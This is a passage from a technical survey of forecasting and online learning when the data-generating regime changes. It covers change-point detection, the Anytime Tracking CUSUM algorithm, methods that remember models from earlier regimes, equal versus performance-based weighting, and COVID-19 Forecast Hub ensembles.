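The hazard, h, is the assumed chance that a regime ends in any given round. The system forecasts by averaging the copies' forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its run length. Adams and MacKay tried this on measurements from drilling a well, with h = 1/250. The probable run length dropped to zero where the readings jumped between layers of rock. Just after each jump, the forecast's error margin widened, as it should when the system has little relevant data.

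The arithmetic of run-length methods resembles that of fixed share, with h in place of the switching rate α. But fixed share assigns probabilities to which model is best now, with each model having learned from the whole past, while run-length methods assign probabilities to when the regime began, with each copy having learned only from its own possible starting point. The two methods give the same results if the copies only run exponential weights over fixed models, but not if the models learn. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2018) combines the two ideas by tracking the best of several models for each possible run length.

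Tracking run lengths also lets a system account for regimes with a typical duration. Under fixed share, the chance of a switch is the same whether the last one came yesterday or a year ago. Koolen and de Rooij let the chance depend on the time since the last switch, and fixed share is the special case where that time has no influence.

The drawback is computation, since every round adds another copy of each model. Over 100,000 rounds, each model's copies need about five billion updates in total, and Koolen and van Erven remark that such an algorithm effectively comes to a stop. To reduce the computation, Adams and MacKay drop the run lengths whose probability has become negligible. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restarts outright instead. It treats every possible start date as a forecaster with a weight, and once any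 later start date has more weight than the oldest one, the system discards everything and begins again.

### One outlier or a new regime

A single strange observation can easily mislead the standard Bayesian method. Suppose the copy with the longest run predicts a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while a fresh copy, which has learned nothing yet, has a standard deviation of about 10. An observation of 6 is then about 5.5 million times more probable under the fresh copy. Even with h = 1/250, the method gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 that a new regime has begun.

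Knoblauch and colleagues explain that giving the predictor heavier tails does little to stop outliers from being mistaken for change points, because the fresh copy gets heavier tails too and the odds depend on the ratio of the probabilities the two assign. Their method instead changes how the system scores an observation. With the usual logarithmic score, an observation's influence keeps growing with its distance from the prediction, whereas with theirs it grows at first and then shrinks, so a distant value has little effect. For linear regression models, they prove that suitable settings prevent any single outlier, however extreme, from making a change point the more probable explanation.

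Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, developed a version that runs about ten times faster. They tested it on artificial sequences of 600 observations with six change points and 2% outliers. About 91% of the changes it reported were real, against 60% for the standard method, and it found slightly more of the real changes (88% against 83%). It took an average of 1.6 rounds to detect a change, against 1.1 for the standard method. They also tested both methods on minute-by-minute stock prices from the day in 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell 150 points in seconds and then recovered. The standard method reported three change points, and the robust one reported none. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022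 and prices stayed down, both methods detected the change.

Some delay is unavoidable if outliers are possible. If up to 1% of observations can be arbitrary, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, which is about the false-alarm probability a system can allow per round if it wants at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 rounds. Tang and colleagues prove that this reasoning gives the right order of delay for very large jumps. They also show that outliers can hide small shifts completely, however long the system waits. With 1% contamination, and ignoring constants, this applies to shifts below about 0.02σ if the data have thin tails like the normal distribution, and below about 0.1σ if the variance is only known to be finite. These results concern contamination in general, and an opponent who plants the outliers can aim them at the detector's weak points.

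### How a missed change hides the next one

Most of the theory assumes one change, or changes large enough and far enough apart for the detector to catch each one. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) drops that assumption. If there is only one change and the detector misses it at first, evidence for it builds as new data arrive. But if there are several, missing one leaves the system comparing new data with a mixture of data from two regimes.

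Take observations with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for 50 rounds, 0.6 for the next 50, and 0.3 from then on. By the end of round 100, the two-sample statistic for a split after round 50 is on average

0.6 ÷ √(1/50 + 1/50) = 3.0

A value of 3 would be convincing in a single planned test, but a detector that tries every split in every round needs about 6, so it probably raises no alarm. The average of all 100 observations so far is 0.3, which equals the mean of the third regime, so a split after round 100 will show no difference on average, however many observations follow. The evidence for the first change weakens as the statistic for a split after round 50 falls from 3.0 to 2.6 by round 150, and eventually towards 2.1.

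Contamination can hide a change when the environment moves back towards an earlier state, but it can also make one easier to detect. If the third mean were 1.2, for example, the mixed reference of 0.3 would make the gap 0.9 instead of 0.6. Even a clean reference would not have guaranteed detection in the original example, because a shift of 0.3 after 50 rounds at 0.6 has a ceiling of 2.1.

### Anytime Tracking CUSUM

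Gafni and colleagues propose an algorithm, Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC), that accepts some missed changes. It has to know the noise level σ, but not the length of the run or the number of changes. In each round it does the following:

1. It calculates the two-sample statistic D for every split of the data since the last restart, and takes the largest.
2. It compares this with a threshold γ. If r is the round of the last restart, n the number of rounds since then, and δ the tolerance for false alarms, then γ² = 6 ln n + 4 ln r + 2 ln(1/δ) + 3.4.
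3. If the statistic reaches γ, it restarts and keeps only the latest observation.
4. It predicts the average of the observations since the last restart.

The threshold rises over time because the number of splits grows, and noise would eventually set off an alarm if the threshold were fixed. The rising threshold keeps the expected number of false alarms to at most δ over a run of any length. For δ = 0.05 and no restart so far, the threshold is 6.1 after 100 rounds and 7.1 after 1,000.

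Gafni and colleagues measure performance by the total squared difference between the prediction and the true mean, which is a harder standard than the best model in a pool. With m stretches, noise σ and a largest difference J between any two means, they prove that ATC's expected total is at most of order

σ²m log T + J²m

They also prove that every algorithm has a total of at least order σ²m log(T/m) in some environment, provided that J is not tiny compared with σ. With 10,000 rounds and 5 stretches, log T is 9.2 and log(T/m) is 7.6, so ATC is close to the best possible, apart from constants and the jump term. It is an open question whether an algorithm could match the lower bound without knowing T and m in advance.

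The lower bound comes from estimation error and detection delay. Even a system that knew every change point would have to estimate each new mean from scratch. Its expected squared error is σ² after one observation, σ²/2 after two, σ²/3 after three, and so on, which adds up to about σ² log(T/m) over a stretch of T/m rounds. A system that has to detect the changes with few false alarms also needs about (σ² log T)/Δ² rounds to react to a shift of Δ. Its squared error in each of those rounds is about Δ², so the delay adds about σ² log T per shift, whatever the shift's size.

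The upper bound rests on a similar cancellation. A smaller gap between the old and new means is harder to detect, but it also causes less prediction error. In the example, the running average lags behind the true mean of 0.6 throughout rounds 51 to 100, and its squared errors from this lag add up to 9.1. The squared statistic at the end is almost the same, at 3.0², or 9.0. Gafni and colleagues prove that the total squared error from an undetected change exceeds σ²D² by at most the square of the gap. Without an alarm, D is below about twice the threshold unless the noise is exceptional, so the error can grow only logarithmically. In the third regime, the undetectable change does not harm the prediction, because the running average is already at the new true mean of 0.3. It could still harm a system that relied on the alarm to retrain its models, since they would have learned from a mixture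 of three regimes.

By the same argument, a change that ATC has missed can reduce the squared statistic for the next change by at most a logarithmic amount, because it left only weak evidence.

### Simulations and a cloud server

In the main simulation, Gafni and colleagues used noise of 1 and five changes, with means of 0, 2, 0.5, 2.5, −1.5 and 1.5. They made the stretch at 0.5 only ten rounds long to provoke missed changes. In the run of 1,200 rounds that they plot, ATC missed the changes into and out of this stretch, which raised its error, but it caught the drop to −1.5 about 400 rounds later. The total error, averaged over 5,000 runs for each length T from 600 to 9,000 rounds, grew in proportion to log T, as the theory predicts. ATC also did better than both a sliding window of 30 rounds and discounting with a factor of 0.98. When they let the number of changes grow almost as fast as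 the run length, in proportion to T/log T, the error grew nearly in proportion to T.

A fixed threshold sometimes works better than a rising one. In another simulation, the mean moved by 0.75 in round 50 and stayed there. A fixed threshold of 4.81 gave lower error than ATC on shorter runs. But its false alarms accumulated, each one discarding good data, and ATC had lower error on the longest runs, of up to 30,000 rounds. By the formulas above, ATC should rarely have detected this change. With only 49 earlier observations, the statistic has a ceiling of about 5.3, and the threshold was already 5.7 when the change came. ATC did well on long runs because new data gradually outweighed the first 49 rounds.

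The real-world test used processor load on Amazon's cloud servers. ATC again had a lower total error than the window and discounting, mainly because it recovered faster after a large jump near the end. The evidence is modest because it comes from a single series. Gafni and colleagues also marked its four change points by hand and took the average between them as the truth, which suits a method that assumes a constant mean between jumps. The algorithm worked with σ set to 1 or 4, but with σ = 0.5 ordinary noise triggered constant restarts and the error kept climbing, so it is safer to overestimate the noise than to underestimate it.

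### The most expensive changes

Gafni and colleagues also looked for the environments that are worst for ATC. If a stretch lasts *a* rounds, the error from a change is at most about the smaller of *a*Δ² and σ²γ². Small shifts add little error because each round's error is small, and large shifts add little because ATC detects them quickly. The worst shifts are near the smallest size ATC can detect, where the two limits are equal.

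The formulas can put numbers on this. Suppose the noise is 1, δ is 0.05, the old regime lasted 200 rounds and the new one lasts another 200. Leaving aside random variation and the error from re-estimating the mean after a restart, the results are:

| Size of shift | Rounds until the alarm | Total squared error from the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 9 |
| 0.5 | none | 25 |
| 0.7 | 169 | 45 |
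| 1 | 55 | 43 |
| 2 | 11 | 42 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 |

The error increases with the size of the shift until the shift is just detectable, at about 0.7, and then stays nearly level. It rises again beyond about 5 because the system cannot avoid being wrong in the first round after a jump. The J²m term in the bound represents this first-round error.

In their stress test, Gafni and colleagues spaced five changes evenly, alternated between two means, and set Δ² to 160σ² log(a)/a. The error was noticeably higher than in a milder environment but still grew only with log T. The test is less extreme than the argument behind it, which concerns shifts that ATC can barely detect. For stretches of 200 rounds, those shifts would be near 0.7, but the formula gives jumps of about 2.1, which ATC detects in about 11 rounds.

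### When to ignore a change

Even a system that knew the exact change point would sometimes do better not to restart. In the setting of the table, a system that restarts at the right moment must estimate the new mean from scratch, which produces a total squared error of about 5.9 over the 200 rounds. Keeping the old data produces only 0.7 from noise, plus about 100Δ² from the outdated mean, so it is better for any shift below 0.23. A system that must first detect the change has even less reason to restart. In the example with 50 rounds at 0 and 50 at 0.6, CUSUM would need 38 rounds to raise an alarm. Restarting then leads to a total error of about 11.6 in the second stretch, compared with 9.8 for not restarting, because only 12 rounds of the regime remain.

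Economists have reached a similar conclusion about forecasting. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2020) developed a test of whether allowing for a change would improve the forecast, rather than whether a change occurred. In many macroeconomic series, changes that mattered for forecasting were much rarer than standard tests suggested. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a summary of an earlier version, describes the changes worth modelling as very large. Boot and Pick also extend their method to a weighted average of two forecasts, one from the data since the change and one from all the data, using the test result to set the weights.

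This tolerance for small changes depends on squared error, under which halving an error quarters the loss. Choosing between models is often different. Suppose two models have been equally good, and the one in use becomes worse by g per round, with noise of 1 in the difference between their losses. At one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, detection takes about 13.8/g² rounds, so the system loses about 13.8/g before the alarm. This loss is 23 for a gap of 0.6 but 138 for a gap of 0.1, so the smaller change does more damage if it lasts the 1,400 rounds that detection takes. Gafni and colleagues note that under absolute error the best possible total grows with √(mT), not with log T. Ignoring a small change in the models' relative performance is therefore right if the regime will end long before the loss adds up, or if a restart would add more loss than it prevents. The calculation also assumes that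 the system can observe both models' losses. If it observes only the losses of the model it uses, it must occasionally try the other one for the detector to have any data.

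## Returning to models that worked before

A restart discards the old record for good, which is wasteful if the old regime comes back, as many do. *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025) lists weather, financial markets, sensor readings and online shopping as sources of data in which old patterns return. Under partial feedback, a system that restarts has to try out all its options again each time. To avoid this, *A Linear Bandit for Seasonal Environments* (2020) keeps a separate learner for each regime.

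A system that keeps its old models can adapt faster when an earlier regime returns. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a system whose concept definitions switched twelve times among four versions. Retraining from scratch took about 202 minutes, while starting from stored versions took about 30. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) simulated three recurring regimes. When its system detected a switch, typically within 15 rounds, it reloaded what it had learned the last time that regime was active. Methods that forget gradually did poorly because data from the wrong regime kept influencing them for many rounds.

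Both systems need to know, or detect, that a change has happened. Weights can do the same job without a detector.

### Freund's problem

In 2000 the computer scientist Yoav Freund asked how well a system can do if the best model switches often, but only among n of the N models it holds, where n is much smaller than N. The system does not know which n models these are or when the switches happen. Fixed share does not use this pattern, because after every switch it treats all N models as equally likely to be best next.

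Counting shows how much there is to gain. Under logarithmic loss, the regret of Bayesian averaging is at most the logarithm of the number of sequences it has to consider. Suppose there are 1,000 models, only 2 of them are ever useful, and the run has 20 stretches:

- Naming the best model afresh in each stretch costs 20 × ln 1000, or about 138 nats.
- Choosing the pair once costs ln 499,500, or 13.1 nats, because there are 499,500 possible pairs. Naming one of the two in each stretch costs another 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats. The total is about 27.

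Either way, the system must also locate the 19 switches. In a run of 2,000 rounds, this adds 105 nats to its loss, and memory cannot reduce that amount.

Freund suggested running fixed share separately on every possible set of n models and weighting the results by their track record. This is feasible for pairs, but 1,000 models can form about 8 trillion sets of five.

### Mixing past posteriors

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, found a much cheaper method. A *posterior* here is the full list of weights just after the exponential update. The method changes only the second step of fixed share:

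1. Apply exponential weights as before. Call the resulting list v_t, and call the equal weights at the start v_0.
2. Blend the current list with the earlier ones:

new weights = (1 − α) × v_t + α × (an average of v_0, v_1, …, v_{t−1})

Fixed share is the special case in which the whole fraction α goes to v_0. Under the *uniform past* scheme, all earlier lists count equally. Under the *decaying past* scheme, a list from d rounds ago counts in proportion to 1/d. Under both schemes, a model that once had a large weight keeps getting some of it back, so it starts from a higher weight when its regime returns.

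Take 1,000 models with η = 0.5 and α = 0.01. Model A is right for 100 rounds, then B for 100, then A again, and the other 998 are always wrong. The table compares fixed share with the uniform past scheme at the two switches:

| | Weight when its regime begins | Rounds until it has over half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| B, new, fixed share | 0.000025 | 21 |
| B, new, uniform past | 0.000004 | 25 |
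| A, returning, fixed share | 0.000025 | 21 |
| A, returning, uniform past | 0.014 | 8 |

A recovers in 8 rounds instead of 21, but B starts more slowly because the scheme gives most of the shared weight to models that have already done well. Bousquet and Warmuth saw the same trade-off in a simulation with 20,000 models, where the best model rotated among ten of them. Fixed share had slightly lower loss than the decaying past scheme during the first cycle through the ten, but clearly higher loss in later cycles.

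Memory of a model can also build up over several stretches in which it is best. In another of their simulations, one model was best for 200 rounds at a time and a second for only 50. Fixed share never gave the second model enough weight within 50 rounds, and did worse than plain exponential weights, which in effect treated the short stretches as noise. With the decaying past scheme, each short stretch left the second model with slightly more weight than before. After five short stretches, it could regain weight quickly enough to be useful.

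*Adaptive Caching by Refetching* (Gramacy, Warmuth and colleagues, 2002) applied the uniform past scheme to caching. A cache is a small, fast memory, and a caching policy determines what to discard when it is full. The best policy varies with the workload, which may change when, for example, a file server answers users' requests by day and makes backups at night. The system simulated twelve policies so that it could score them all, and used the one with the largest weight to control the real cache.

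On a week of requests from one workstation, the best single policy did not have the requested item in the cache 5.5% of the time. The switching system initially missed 6.1%, because the cache still held what the previous policy had kept. The rate fell to 4.7% when the system also refetched, in the background, items that the new policy would have kept. Choosing the right old model quickly was therefore not enough, since the cache contents also had to match it. Gramacy and colleagues compared their system with single policies but not with fixed share, so the result supports switching in general more than it supports remembering which models worked before.

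### Paying twice for each switch

The guarantee for mixing past posteriors is weaker than the counting argument suggests. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, 2012) explains why by showing that the method is Bayesian averaging over hypotheses that each pair one model with a timetable of when it is awake. A sleeping model adopts the combined forecast of the others. Because the timetables are independent, a switch from model A to model B needs one timetable in which A falls asleep at that moment and another in which B wakes up, so the guarantee has to account for the timing of each switch twice.

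This independence is also what makes the method fast, as it avoids considering whole sets of models. But the second payment can use up most of the saving. For 2,000 rounds, 20 stretches and 2 useful models, the bounds on tracking regret in nats are:

| | 1,000 models | 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Counting argument, with timing | 132 | 146 |
| Fixed share | 246 | 384 |
| Decaying past (Bousquet and Warmuth) | 251 | 264 |
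| Timetables with a simpler prior (Koolen and colleagues) | 229 | 242 |

With 1,000 models, the original method's guarantee is slightly worse than fixed share's, and the later version's is only 7% better. In theory, memory becomes valuable when the pool is very large, because a good model is then much easier to find again than to find the first time. These are worst-case bounds, though, and the simulations show a clearer advantage.

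Robinson and Herbster (2021) point out in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* that the earlier memory bounds are worse than the fixed-share bound once the number of useful models, n, is even a moderate fraction of the number of switches, unless the pool is very large. Their method avoids the double penalty the first time each model becomes the best. Under mild assumptions on N, its bound beats fixed share's whenever at least one switch goes back to an earlier model. One of their two versions sets a minimum weight for each model based on its past, and moves weight only when some model would fall below its minimum. This suits investment systems, where every change of weights requires a trade.

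### Bounded losses

For losses with a fixed range, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory*, get a similar result by assembling standard parts. One ordinary learner weights all N models. In addition, each model has its own small learner with just two options, "trust this model now" and "don't". The system picks a model with probability proportional to its weight times its current level of trust. The main learner has to find each useful model only once, and the small learners, which can run fixed share, handle the switching. The tracking regret is then of order

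√(T(m ln T + n ln N))

Without memory, the second term is m ln N. For the run with 1,000 models, memory lowers the bound from about 760 to 580, leaving out constants. Most of the remaining 580 comes from m ln T, the term that accounts for the switch times being unknown.

All this assumes full feedback. Under partial feedback, Zheng and colleagues find that the same approach gives a negligible improvement in general, because most of the loss comes from trying out N models. They find a real gain only in special cases, such as when few models have any loss in a given round.

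### When the choices are continuous

Sometimes a system chooses a setting of d numbers, such as the parameters of a forecasting model, instead of picking from a list. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) studied this form of Freund's problem in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*. One could lay a fine grid over all the settings, treat each grid point as a model and apply Bousquet and Warmuth's method. For a class of losses that includes squared error on a bounded range, the regret would be of order nd + k, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of switches. But the number of grid points, and so the computation, grows exponentially with d. The best fast algorithm known relearns the setting after every switch, and its regret is of order dk.

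Assos and colleagues show that much of this gap is unavoidable. Even if the best setting only alternates between two points, no fast algorithm can guarantee regret substantially below k√d. With d = 100 and 1,000 switches, the three expressions equal 1,200 for the grid, 100,000 for the known fast algorithm and 10,000 for the limit.

The proof assumes that no fast algorithm can detect a moderately large, fully connected group hidden in a random hypergraph, a network whose links join more than two points. Assumptions of this kind are unproved but widely used. Assos and colleagues convert such a network into a sequence of losses. If the network contains a hidden group, alternating between two settings does well on those losses. A fast learner with low regret would have to do well too, and its success would reveal the group.

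The result does not apply to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, because relearning under them is so easy that memory adds little. Where the result does apply, it is a reason to store a short list of concrete models, since choosing from a list is fast and rediscovering an old setting in a large space may be slow.

### Models that keep learning

Bringing back an old model helps only if it still predicts well, and data from other regimes can spoil a model that keeps learning. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) gives the example of a model that estimates how often a 1 occurs in a sequence with a block of ones, a block of zeros and another block of ones. With 100 outcomes per block, the model gives the next outcome a 0.99 probability of being a 1 after the first block, 0.5 after the second and only 0.67 after the third. A copy that had learned only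 from the ones would start the third block at 0.99.

The system therefore needs to store models in the state they had reached and decide whether that state should change while they are not in use. Koolen and van Erven compare this to watching television. During a commercial break, a model of the programme should freeze, since the programme will resume where it left off. If the viewer changes channel, the model should allow for the time that passes, since the programme continues while the viewer is away.

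Returning to earlier models also requires storage. The uniform past scheme stores only 2N numbers because it keeps a running average. The decaying past scheme stores N numbers for every past round, although Bousquet and Warmuth reduce this to about N log t by merging old lists into blocks. Copies of large models take up far more space than the weights assigned to them, so a practical system must limit how many copies it keeps and may delete one shortly before it is needed.

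### When an old model only seems to fit

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, tested how much stored knowledge helps when an old regime returns. They used a pretrained neural network that classifies new table rows from labelled rows supplied with them, without retraining, so its stored "models" are sets of labelled rows. Over the first five batches after an old regime returned, a system that kept only the latest rows was 17% to 51% accurate, while one given the right stored rows was at least 99% accurate. But discarding all rows when a change was detected already gave 81% to 88%. Some regimes took only 50 rows to relearn and others more than 1,000, and memory is useful mainly for regimes that are slow to relearn.

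Memory can be worse than restarting if the stored sets mix data from different regimes. Wu and colleagues found that memory improved accuracy over restarting by 3.09 percentage points when each stored set came from a single regime. When they shifted the regime boundaries by 200 rows, so that stored sets mixed rows from two regimes, memory lowered accuracy by 3.67 points. An error in detecting when a regime ended can therefore reduce accuracy long afterwards.

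Their own system keeps at most twelve stored sets of data, and adds new data to a set only if using that set would raise the error on the new data by at most 2 percentage points. It also blends its forecast with one based only on the latest rows, which limits how much total recent loss relying on memory can cause, whatever the data. It beat the latest-rows method on 24 of 29 real data streams.

A new regime can also resemble an old one at first and then depart from it, as when a recession begins like the previous one but ends differently. Giving remembered models a head start is useful when an old regime returns, but here it makes the system adopt the wrong model sooner, and new evidence has to overcome that head start.

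An opponent can produce this resemblance on purpose. In the example with 1,000 models, an opponent who wants to make the system rely on A again has to imitate A's old regime for 8 rounds under the uniform past scheme, compared with 21 under fixed share. The regret bounds still hold, because A predicts well during the imitation. But, as with fixed share, they guarantee nothing about any single round, so the opponent can imitate the old regime while little is at stake and stop just before an important decision. The blend used by Wu and colleagues does not prevent this, because recent data would also favor A.

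## Keeping the weights nearly equal

The methods so far all move weight towards models that have predicted well, either recently or in an earlier regime. This helps only if good results reflect skill, but the short record just after a regime change can be mostly luck. The alternative is to give every model about the same weight.

### How little twenty rounds reveal

Suppose model A is right in 70% of rounds and model B in 65%, and their errors are independent. Over 20 rounds, A should be right about 14 times and B about 13. But the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3, so chance often outweighs A's expected lead of 1. B scores higher than A 31% of the time, and they tie 13% of the time. A system that picks the model with the higher score, and tosses a coin after a tie, therefore picks the worse model 37% of the time.

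To cut that to 5%, the system needs about

2.7 × (variance of the difference in one round) ÷ (gap in accuracy)²

rounds. Here the variance is 0.4375 and the gap is 0.05, which gives about 470 rounds. For a system that gets one score a week, that is nine years.

Models that tend to fail in the same rounds are easier to compare, because only rounds where they disagree help to separate them. If A and B disagree in 10% of rounds instead of 44%, about 105 rounds are enough. The comparison gets harder with more models. Among ten models that are all 65% accurate, the best score over 20 rounds will on average be 81%.

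Averaging forecasts cancels out part of their errors, and equal weights already capture most of this benefit. This is a better argument for equal weights than noise, which doesn't justify them on its own because picking the leader after 20 rounds gives an expected accuracy of 68.2%, slightly better than the 67.5% from picking at random.

When two forecasts of the same quantity have independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.2, the better forecast alone has an expected squared error of 1. The equal average has 0.55, and the ideal weights (54.5% and 45.5%) have 0.545, which is less than 1% lower. But the system has to estimate the ideal weights, and if the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, mistakes in the estimate add about 0.54/n to the expected squared error after n rounds. After 20 rounds, the estimated weights give an expected squared error about 4% higher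 than equal weights do, and they need about 120 rounds to match them.

The result is different when one model is much worse than the other. If the variances are 1 and 5, the equal average has an expected squared error of 1.5, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. The ideal weighting puts 0.83 on the better forecast, and estimated weights become more accurate than equal ones within a few rounds.

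### Regret to the average

*Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, by Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, studies the same trade-off without assuming anything about how the data arise. Besides ordinary regret, it measures regret to the average, the system's total loss minus the average of the models' total losses. If the system's loss is the weighted average of its models' losses, equal weights always have zero regret to the average.

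Equal weights can do better than exponential weights when the models' advantages are brief. On the earlier sequence where two models take turns being right, exponential weights lost about 112 in 200 rounds, while equal weights would have lost 99.75. Exponential weights did worse because they shift toward a model each time it is right, just before it is wrong. Equal weights do badly when one model's advantage lasts. In the example with a single change from A to B, they lose 100, while fixed share loses 12.3.

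Even-Dar and colleagues prove that a large class of rules cannot have low regret of both kinds. With two models, the class covers any rule whose weights depend only on the difference between the models' total scores, as those of exponential weights do. The proof uses two sequences:

1. One model is always right and the other always wrong. Let ρ be the number of rounds the rule needs to raise the better model's weight from one half or less to two thirds. The system loses at least 1/3 in each of these rounds, so its regret to the best model is at least ρ/3.
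2. At some point in those ρ rounds, the weight must have risen by at least 1/(6ρ) in a single round. An opponent brings the scores to that point and then lets the models take turns being right, so that the weight keeps moving up and down by that amount. Each pair of rounds adds at least 1/(6ρ) to the regret to the average, or about T/(12ρ) in all. The opponent finally lets the other model catch up, so both finish with the same score.

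Multiplying the two results gives roughly T/36, whatever ρ is. A rule that reacts quickly has low regret to the best model but can fall behind the average, and a slow rule has the opposite problem. Adding an extra model that always outputs the average does not help, because exponential weights would have to start with almost all the weight on that model to stay close to the average.

A system can escape this limit by starting with nearly equal weights and reacting faster only after one model has built up a large lead. Even-Dar and colleagues call their method Phased Aggression. It divides its weight between the equal average and an ordinary rule, such as exponential weights, whose regret is at most R:

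1. It starts with a share of 1/R on the ordinary rule and the rest on the equal average.
2. When the best model's lead over the average since the start of the phase reaches 2R, it restarts the ordinary rule and doubles its share.
3. It repeats this until the ordinary rule has all the weight.

The system can fall at most 1 behind the average in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. But each completed phase puts it ahead of the average by at least that phase's limit. When the third phase starts, for example, it has gained at least 1 + 2 = 3, and it can lose at most 4 during that phase. It therefore never ends up more than 1 behind the average.

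This protection weakens the guarantee on regret to the best model. With 10 models and 10,000 rounds, exponential weights keeps that regret below R, which is about 107, while Phased Aggression guarantees only that it stays below about 1,660. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable, since any algorithm whose regret to the best model is of order √T can have regret of order √T to the average.

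Neither measure accounts for regime changes. Phased Aggression also never reduces the ordinary rule's share after raising it, so after a regime change it may react to noise as much as exponential weights would, unless a detector restarts it.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemic forecasting provides a large practical test. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths, and later of cases, from dozens of research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2023), Ray, Brooks and colleagues report the experiments behind the Hub's choice of method. They note that in earlier work on infectious diseases, equal weights had often done about as well as weights based on past performance.

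The teams forecast one to four weeks ahead for each state, giving a range of possible values as well as a central estimate. Ray and colleagues compared four ways of combining these forecasts. Two were untrained, the plain mean and the plain median of all models. The other two were a weighted mean and a weighted median, trained as follows:

- Each week they scored every model on the previous 12 weeks, relative to a baseline that simply projected the latest figure forward, and kept the ten best.
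- They gave each of the ten a weight proportional to e^(−θ × its relative score), where a lower score is better. This is the formula of exponential weights, applied to a window of recent results.
- They set θ each week to the value that would have worked best over the window. A value of zero gives equal weights.

The researchers developed the methods on forecasts up to April 2021, then tested them unchanged on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. They trained the methods only on the figures available at the time. Health departments often revised their counts later, and training on the revised counts would have given the weighted methods an unfair advantage.

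Up to April 2021, the trained methods did better on average than the untrained ones. In the test that followed, they were still better for deaths but worse for cases, so past success was an unreliable guide even for choosing how to combine models.

For deaths, the trained median beat the plain median in nearly every week, because a few models were consistently good. Ray and colleagues suggest that these models were consistent because deaths follow cases. A model that uses recent case counts can predict a turn in deaths in one wave after another. Cases have no comparable early signal, so the models with the best recent record were often those that just extended the current trend.

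The trained method for cases did well for months while the pool included one strong model, but that model's team stopped submitting in June 2021, and the weight shifted to a model called Karlen-pypm. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained method had increased Karlen-pypm's weight just as its performance fell. The same thing happened in January 2022 with another model, which predicted the rise of the Omicron wave and then overshot the peak.

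Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week afterwards and found them only weakly related to the best weights of the week before. A better training rule might therefore have helped only somewhat.

#### The median and the lone model

Component forecasts also failed outright, through software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021 Ohio reported a large spike in deaths that had occurred in earlier weeks, and some models then forecast far too many deaths. A single such failure can badly distort a mean. If nine models forecast 100 deaths and one forecasts 10,000, the mean is 1,090 and the median is 100. The plain mean was about as good as the plain median in most weeks, but occasionally it was badly wrong. The Hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

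The median also limits the influence of an outlying model that is right. When only Karlen-pypm predicted the Delta wave, the plain median stayed close to the many models that were wrong. A system cannot easily remove failures without also removing a model like this, because until the outcome is known, both are forecasts far from the rest.

Limiting the weight of any one model is a compromise between equal weights and fully trained ones. Ray and colleagues tested several limits in hindsight. For cases, a limit of 20% or 30% greatly improved the trained median, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, limits of 30% or more made little difference, because no model's weight had often exceeded them. A limit of 10%, which gives the ten chosen models equal weights, did worse for both. The Hub adopted the trained median for deaths in November 2021 and added a 30% limit in January 2022.

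In Europe the same trained methods did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European teams covered only a few countries, so in many countries most of the ten chosen models had no forecast, and the remaining few received all the weight. Ray and colleagues did not test a version adapted to these gaps, so the result may be due more to selecting ten models than to weighting them.

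### Studies that favor weighting

Two other studies of the Hub's forecasts are more favorable to performance weights. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, compared methods on up to 60 models over more than 80 weeks. One method gave each model a weight inversely proportional to its past error score, so a model with twice the error got half the weight. These are the improvements over the plain mean, averaged over the country and its states, where a "95% range" is one that should contain the outcome 95% of the time:

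| | New deaths, 95% range | New deaths, all ranges | Cumulative deaths, 95% range | Cumulative deaths, all ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 8.3% | 6.6% | 65.2% | 43.2% |
| Inverse-score weights | 11.7% | 3.8% | 32.4% | 23.3% |
| Best model so far | −20.1% | −19.7% | 25.2% | 17.5% |

Weighting was better than the median only for the 95% range of new deaths. The cumulative forecasts contained many extreme values, which affect any average, weighted or not. For new deaths, using only the model with the best record was about 20% worse than the plain mean, so a record good enough for setting mild weights may still be too poor for choosing a single model.

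A version that adjusted how strongly the weights followed the models' past performance was also less stable. On new deaths over all ranges, it was 5.7% better than the mean in the first half of the test and 2.9% worse in the second. The simple inverse-score weights beat the mean in both halves. Taylor and Taylor also used death counts as revised by January 2022, an advantage that Ray and colleagues avoided.

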